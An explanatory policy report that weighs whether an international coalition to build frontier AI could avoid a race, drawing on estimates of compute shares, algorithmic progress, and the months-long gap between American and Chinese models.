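# When could an international coalition build advanced AI together without a race?

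## What an international AI project is and what it would need to work

An international AI project is a single programme in which several governments fund and oversee the development of the most capable AI possible at the time. None yet exists on the scale of the leading American companies. Its proponents have different aims. Countries without a leading AI developer want secure access to the technology and some say over it. Researchers who worry about its dangers want to end the race that gives every developer a reason to hurry. Ending the race is harder because it depends on what happens outside the project as well as inside it.

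Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers make such a system in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, often for months. The run gradually adjusts the model weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid for the run.

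Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. By Belfield's count, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

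Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The research organisation Forethought uses a stricter definition in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which reserves the term for AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Some proposals for a joint project aim to build AGI and then more advanced AI, while others aim only to keep up with the most capable AI systems.

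Most international activity on AI in 2026 was about rules rather than building AI jointly. Nobody offered to train a model together at either of two events that year. At a G7 lunch in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on standards (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*), but no binding commitment followed. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

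In December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027.

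### One project for the whole world

The more ambitious proposals respond to the worry that developers will cut precautions short because they take time. If a developer spends four months testing a model, its rivals have four months to catch up. This matters little when they are years behind, but when they are only weeks behind, they could overtake it, so every developer has a reason to shorten its tests and to expect the others to do the same. A race, in this sense, is a contest in which fear of being overtaken makes developers skip precautions they would otherwise take, which need not happen in ordinary competition over price or quality.

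In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed to abolish the rivals. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. The states that signed its treaty would outlaw every other training run above a set amount of compute, require cloud-computing companies to block such runs, and check each other's enforcement. Later they would track the chips themselves and deny them to states that stayed out. The suggested ceiling was 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so the ban would have covered models smaller than one already on the market. (Forethought's draft treaty of January 2026 puts the line at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.)

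Researchers in the consortium would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs they could prove safe. If that worked, they would slowly extend those abilities. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Staff would work in separate compartments without internet access. They would undergo background checks and sign secrecy agreements, which they could go to prison for breaking. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral host such as Singapore. The United States and China could champion the project, every other country could join, and all members would share the benefits.

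Hausenloy and colleagues concede difficulties with their proposal, two of which persist. First, admitting more countries makes the ban more effective but the secrets harder to keep, so they would open the ban to every country and limit the most advanced research to a chosen few. Second, a ceiling on compute controls AI only while compute remains a good guide to what a model can do. As algorithms improve, a smaller training run produces the same ability, so the ceiling has to come down.

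*Taking control* (2023), which also calls for MAGIC, argues that the ban, by capping compute globally, would let the consortium do its research without getting locked into a race. This seems right, and it means that the ban, more than the consortium itself, would prevent a race, since a joint laboratory with competitors would be one more competitor. But Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban, which is the main difficulty.

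### Three coalitions, by who stays outside

Later proposals took politics into account again and had smaller coalitions building AI together. The most important feature of each coalition is which states remain outsiders, meaning states that can build frontier AI, are not in the coalition and have not agreed to hold back.

A US-led group of democracies leaves China outside. In 2024 Belfield outlined a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies, which would begin with a pilot and absorb the remaining projects later. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after and modelled on the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Washington would make the day-to-day decisions. Forethought would invite China to join as an ordinary member. China would no longer be an outsider if it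 accepted, or if it merely stopped training frontier models in a way others could verify.

The natural members of a group without the United States and China are the middle powers, countries that have money, researchers and industry but cannot sustain frontier development alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that such countries could reach the frontier by pooling their resources. In June 2026, after the US government had used export controls to shut down the frontier model Fable 5, Leicht estimated in *The Moonshot* that such a project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. The new European laboratory has this kind of membership but a far smaller budget.

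A project that includes both the United States and China has no outsider of comparable power, as long as both keep their word. MAGIC is the model case, but more recent plans have the two countries restrain AI together rather than build it together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that its writers present as a recommendation, has the two governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the central part of the plan is a joint regulatory regime.

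Popular names blur these differences. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* lists a "Manhattan project", a "CERN" and an "Intelsat" for AI among the possible models. The Manhattan version is an American project competing with a Chinese one, so it doesn't meet the definition of a joint project.

### Two tests

A joint project could benefit its members even if it didn't prevent a race. Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership could be worth its cost without leading the frontier, since it would make its members less dependent on foreign systems. But to prevent a race, a project must meet two conditions. Its members, and the companies on their territory, must not race each other, and outsiders must not force the project to skip precautions.

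Suppose ten countries close their separate programmes and put everything into one laboratory. It finishes a model, and the safety staff ask for six months to examine it. An outsider is three months behind and progressing as fast as the laboratory did. It would draw level halfway through the examination and be three months ahead by the end. The governing board foresees this and allows only ten weeks. The project passes the inside test because nobody within the coalition raced, but it fails the outside test because competition with the outsider cut the examination short.

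Suppose instead that the outsider is three years behind, but two of the ten members keep national laboratories working on the same technology. The project could take its six months without danger from abroad. But each national laboratory fears that the other will reach the market first, so both release early. The coalition fails the inside test even though it passes the outside one. Joining a shared laboratory is not enough to prevent this, which is why Forethought would have members stop all frontier training outside the project.

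Neither test measures whether the project uses its time well. A laboratory under no pressure can still be careless, and Forethought lists incompetence caused by bureaucracy as one way an international project might turn out worse than an American one.

### The argument in six premises

The case that a coalition could pass both tests comes down to these premises:

1. Compute drives progress: developers with much more of it build more capable AI.
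2. No outsider has a large lead over the coalition.
3. The coalition moves fast enough to stay ahead of every outsider, or to catch up if it begins behind.
4. It starts in time, before others have already built the systems it exists to build carefully.
5. The members stay, and keep their own programmes closed.
6. The project can keep its secrets at a cost in money and speed that the members will bear.

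The inside test depends on premise 5, while the outside test needs all six premises. The premises also trade off against one another. A coalition that is far ahead can work slowly for a while, but it cannot count on that lead if its work leaks.

The assumption that compute drives AI progress favours an American-led coalition and hurts the prospects of one made up of middle powers. Abecassis and colleagues give figures for compute in October 2025, in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip: 1,079,000 in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. If compute drives progress, an American-led group begins with about five times China's supply, while the middle powers of the G7 begin with about a third of China's and 7 per cent of America's. If it does not, the middle powers have better prospects, and the American-led group loses its chief advantage over China. A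 ban that relies on counting chips would also be less effective. Belfield calls continued scaling his key assumption and says his institutions would be "much less motivating" without it, for instance if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

The premise about leads is also least favorable to the middle powers, since they would start behind two outsiders. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together to invest more than $700 billion of capital in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close to matching that spending. The European laboratory's first billion is tiny by comparison. A project that trails falls further behind with every month of testing, so it faces pressure from the first day to skip precautions.

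A coalition of middle powers would also start behind the United States and China, so it would have to progress faster than both to catch up. An American-led project has an easier task, because it could move somewhat more slowly than China and still stay ahead for a time. How long would depend on the size of its lead and the difference in speed. Even so, Forethought counts the risk that bureaucracy lets competitors catch up as a main drawback of making an AI project international. If the United States and China both joined, members would lose some benefits by moving slowly, but little else.

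A project that includes both powers is the most at risk of starting too late. Forethought expects a small group to reach agreement faster than a large one. Belfield thinks his institutions may take years or decades to build, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of the five phases in his plan. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* reports that Leicht expects the middle powers' bill to grow by about $100 billion with every six months of waiting.

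Leicht doubts most that the middle powers would stay in a project, because Washington could lure them away one at a time. He imagines it offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether anyone could count on Britain to refuse. A departure would do the most damage to a project that included both the United States and China, because whichever left would immediately become an outsider that had much of what the project had learned.

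Secrecy matters most to the American-led group. Its advantage over China would lie partly in model weights and methods that can be copied, so a single theft could erase a lead that took years to build. More member states mean more people and sites to protect. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that even single companies had not reached the third of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. At that level, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The highest levels are meant for attacks by states.

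Outsiders also have more reason to steal from the project as it becomes more successful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Outside states that foresaw this would be more likely to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety in their own programmes, or use force against the project. Forethought therefore proposes giving them large benefits from the technology and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

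## Whether AI progress comes from computing power

A developer can improve its models by training them with more compute or by finding methods that use compute more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the amount of physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. Anson Ho explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. If a new method reaches last year's level of ability with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. A developer that uses the new method with as much compute as last year gets a model that would have needed three times as much under the old method.

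Suppose compute grows 4-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 12-fold. Because the two factors multiply, a fair split of the growth needs logarithms. Compute's share is log 4 divided by log 12, or 56 per cent, and algorithms account for the other 44 per cent.

Both rates are realistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models, and 3-fold is a common estimate for algorithms. Cheaper chips explain little of the growth in compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the rest must have come from spending, which would have had to triple every year. The word "algorithms" is also misleading,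 since the usual estimates include better training data, which Ho suspects accounts for most of the gain.

### Why a coalition would prefer compute to matter most

Governments can buy compute and pool it. Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and sell for similar prices worldwide, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, while the cost of training it is the same for one country as for twenty. Each new coalition member therefore lowers the others' share of the training cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading machine of 2030 would need two million chips and $200 billion of hardware if trends continued.

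Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count and exporters can withhold. Few countries control their manufacture. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Algorithms are much harder to control. Researchers can memorize them and take them abroad, and governments can't buy algorithms that haven't been invented yet.

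Money doesn't buy compute quickly, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Building is therefore slow in several of the countries most likely to join a middle-power project.

Governments also do not own most of the compute on their territory. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If the US government joined a project, it would have to rent these companies' chips, requisition them or bring the companies in.

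### What the early estimates measured

The first studies treated algorithmic progress as a steady trend. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated from data on hundreds of language models that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year. They put the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

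Later work used other data and produced a wider range of estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running a model on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out cheaper hardware, which left about 3-fold a year. For Meta's first Llama models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated 5-fold, with a range from 2 to 10. The highest figure, 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of ability.

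The error bars on the estimates Ho collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. These studies require each model's training compute, a measure of its ability and its release date, but developers often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Some of the statistics are also doubtful. Ho admits that one of his papers wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good software on any given date, and that correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

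Ho's best guess is nevertheless that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. If compute grows 4-fold a year, algorithms account for between a third and three-quarters of the growth in effective compute across that range. The historical record therefore doesn't show how much of an advantage chips give a coalition.

### Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

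Splitting progress into compute and algorithms assumes that a better algorithm helps everyone by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Compared with the designs in use before 2017, all the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for data and other untested factors brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a 290-fold gap.

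They then trained models of different sizes in two designs, the Transformer used in today's language models and the older LSTM it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extending both curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. A better rule for balancing model size against training data multiplied this gain by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the Transformer and the balancing rule, made up 88 per cent of that total, measured in logarithms.

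Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic progress may have brought as little as a 20-fold gain for a developer working with only 10¹⁶ FLOP. On that estimate, the largest developers gained more than a hundred times as much from the same inventions. A country with few chips can therefore miss most of the benefit even if it reads every paper. The split of 56 to 44 per cent would then understate the importance of compute, because much of the progress attributed to algorithms appeared only as training runs grew.

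*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It sorted well-known innovations by whether they needed large amounts of compute, and found that the most important ones tended to. On a small model, those innovations had no effect or slightly harmed performance. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues, estimated progress at only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

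The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 depends on extending a curve across about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in its slope would change the figure a great deal. The experiments also cover nothing invented after 2023, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and Berg estimated that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to using about 10 times as much training compute. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The result seems solid for the Transformer, the biggest change of the period, but it is unclear whether it holds for the methods behind recent progress, which a coalition would rely on.

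### Whether research needs compute

An outsider with few chips could lead in algorithmic ideas if finding them takes little compute. Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

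Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues counts only some of China's chips, but even those would be enough for more than 200 such projects at once.

But Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that an idea still holds in a large model. That later work may need the most computing power. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others look worthless until someone tries them on a large model. Barnett's evidence is therefore compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, because a laboratory with little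 computing power can invent plenty of methods but has more trouble telling which are worth a frontier training run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more research labour can make up for less compute. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had divided their resources between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024, using this equation:

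ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. The coefficient σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how strongly a developer shifts from people to compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to achieve anything.

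The data gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that chips are easy to replace. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of frontier models, on the theory that a useful experiment has to grow with the model it is meant to improve. Although compute had become much cheaper, experiments near the frontier had become more expensive, and σ fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether experiments have to grow with models. The lower estimate also relies on an assumption that every developer had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Whitfill and Wu made this assumption because they lacked better data, and they warn that it could make the result badly wrong.

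*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of compute: running experiments, running AI systems that help with research, and training the finished model. A shortage in any of the three can hold up progress. An outsider that needs few chips for experiments may still lack enough to train the model its researchers have designed.

### Who has the compute

The blueprint's chip counts come from Epoch AI data and are useful as a ratio but not as totals. Its counts for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 total about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. The Chinese count is especially incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because they cover only systems Epoch AI could verify and China discloses little.

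A newer method uses customs records to track chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so its records show where most of them go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines such records with estimates of domestic production and reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American advantage over China is therefore about 7 to 1, rather than the blueprint's 5 to 1.

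| What the figure covers | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, October 2025, in H100-equivalents | 1,079,000 | 231,000 | 79,000 (rest of the G7) | Abecassis and colleagues |
| Share of known cluster performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Share of compute since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |

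The gap in computing power between the United States and China is widening. The United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

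Smuggling makes China's total compute hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies that China had around 2 million in total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world total at about 11 per cent, which is about 1.9 million if the world total is Stanford's figure of 17.1 million.

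The middle powers look somewhat better in the trade data, where countries outside the United States and China together have about 18 per cent. But that figure includes the Gulf states, India and Malaysia as well as Europe and Japan, and American companies own some of the chips counted. The European Union alone has less than 5 per cent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

All these stocks are growing fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has slowed recently. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while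 raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world's entire stock of chips from a year ago makes up only 38 per cent of today's stock. A coalition that pooled its members' chips and then stopped buying would lose more than 60 per cent of its share within a year. Starting late is also less of a handicap in chips than it first appears, because a country's share of the stock soon reflects its share of recent purchases. The middle powers mainly lack a budget for the next two years' chips.

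### A cheap breakthrough outside the coalition

If an outsider with a seventh of the coalition's compute discovers a way to train models seven times as efficiently, its effective compute equals the coalition's. Once the coalition learns the method, it gets the same improvement and regains its sevenfold lead, so the outsider keeps its relative gain only while the method stays secret. If the method works better at large scale, as the Transformer did, the coalition gains more from it than the outsider does.

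A breakthrough would therefore permanently cancel a large advantage in chips only if it stayed secret or if more breakthroughs kept following it. Even a temporary loss of that advantage could do damage, because a project halfway through a long safety examination would learn that its rival had caught up and might not know how long it would take to copy the method.

Ordinary algorithmic progress also helps a follower. In Ho's view, an improvement of several-fold a year makes it less surprising that DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less compute, especially if it trained on the outputs of stronger models. Stanford HAI also cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which is nearly 90 times smaller than xAI's Grok 4 but does about as well on several benchmarks because its training data was carefully selected. But matching an existing model is easier than being the first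 to build a better one, and the leader can apply the same efficiency gains to more compute.

A coalition of middle powers would have fewer chips than its rivals, so it would have reason to hope for a breakthrough that needs little computing power, rather than fear one. Abecassis and colleagues want such a coalition to concentrate on research that does not depend on matching anyone's scale. If the largest gains do need scale, this approach is unlikely to reach the frontier, though it could still produce useful models at an affordable cost.

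### AI systems that do most of the research

Companies are already handing research over to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The paper estimates that if AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

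If AI could replace human researchers, computing power would supply the researchers as well as their experiments. This would help an American-led coalition and take away much of what the middle powers could offer. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that scarce talent would then matter less.

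Progress also depends on software. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals the compute available to run them, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms and divided by the compute needed to run one. An outsider with a seventh of the coalition's chips could therefore run as many AI researchers if its software were seven times as good. Those researchers would then improve the software further.

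Whether that loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research effort, usually written r. If total research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2 to the power r. When r is above 1, better software adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find, and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. An outsider that automated its research slightly earlier might then get ahead of a coalition with several times as many chips.

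The need for compute to run experiments could prevent this. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest software alone cannot cause such an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. If they do, the side with more chips keeps its advantage even after automation.

The published models differ mostly in how far they assume AI progress depends on computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that research speeds up less than proportionally with compute, so four times the research compute doubles the pace. Ho expects compute to be a strong constraint, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in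 software within a year. That chance is too high for a coalition to ignore, because a lead in chips would protect it least if software improved that fast.

### A plateau in the returns to scale

Larger training runs might also stop producing much more capable models. An outsider with a fraction of the coalition's compute would then catch up a little later and stay even. The coalition could still use its extra chips to run more copies of its models and more experiments, but the chips would no longer give it more capable models than the outsider's.

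This would weaken the first premise without necessarily starting a race. While everyone is stuck at about the same level, a project loses little by spending six months on safety tests. The danger is that somebody finds a way to advance again. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* predicts that researchers will turn to methods that need less compute if hardware or data stop growing. The coalition's chips would help it less in finding those methods.

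The supply of chips could level off instead, while compute remained just as useful. The leading companies have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Once they use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production, and investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress would slow as well. Shares of the world's chips would then change slowly. An American-led coalition would keep its advantage over China for longer, and the middle powers would find it much harder to buy their way in.

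## How large a lead is, and how large it has to be

The second premise requires that no outsider have a large lead over the coalition. An American-led coalition would start ahead of China, so the relevant questions are how large its own lead is and how many months of precautions that lead allows. A developer's lead is the number of months its closest follower would need, at the follower's present pace, to reach the developer's present level. Nobody can observe this number directly, so analysts estimate it from test scores and release dates, or compare chips instead. For the United States and China in 2026, their estimates ranged from about six weeks to more than two years.

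### Months, scores and chips

To estimate a lead in months, analysts usually take the follower's best model, find when the leader first had one as good, and count the months between. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 in September 2024 and its o1 scored 143 that December, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek was therefore four months behind if o1-mini counts as R1's equal, but one month behind if o1 does. To make the estimate less dependent on which model is chosen, some analysts fit a smooth line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

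A forward-looking estimate of the lead is the time the follower is expected to take to reach the leader's best current model. A project needs this figure to decide how long it can stop for tests, but the figure depends on what the follower does next.

The ECI combines more than fifty benchmarks into one number with a method from educational testing, item response theory. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

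expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Fitting the equation to all known results at once gives every model a capability score, even those not tested on every benchmark.

In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 158. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap represents about four months of progress. The gap is 3 per cent, but percentages mean little on this scale because it has no natural zero.

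Newspapers often report the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which does not show a government how many months of lead it has. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Business Today (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March.

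Converting points into months is also unreliable. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At the frontier's longer-run average of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier has recently moved faster than that, in which case a month's lead now represents more progress than it used to.

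The lead is much larger when measured in chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) of Forethought puts the American advantage over China at about 9 to 1, compared with the 7 to 1 implied by Epoch AI's trade data. If China's chip stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's did recently, China would need between two years and two years and four months to reach the present American level. Parrack therefore describes a lead of several years in compute but only a few months in research and development.

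### The gap between American and Chinese models

From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. By SCSP's reading of the index Epoch used, the gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, then grew to 9 by November. In the middle of that period, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, but on this index they did not.

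In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and cyber security. Two used questions that developers could not have trained on. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this cushion might be gone. Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models, and it cost 40 per cent less. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12.

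*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis, put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the ECI, Kimi K3 fell between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. The analysis favours the ECI because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, so that index is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks had a similar bias and included no serious mathematics or cyber security. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

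The size of the gap depends on the field, as cyber security shows. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. These tests were preliminary and covered only one field, but it is one where governments particularly want a lead.

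| What the estimate compares | Method | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of each country, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | ECI, backward-looking | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 and released American models, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, backward-looking | 1.2 to 1.6 months | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
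| The same models | ECI, backward-looking | 4.4 to 5.3 months | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| AI compute in each country, October 2026 | Ratio of national totals | about 9 to 1 | Parrack |

This evidence best fits a gap of four to eight months in general ability. But the Kimi K3 figures date from July, and American companies have released stronger models since. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightened controls on chips and acted against copying.

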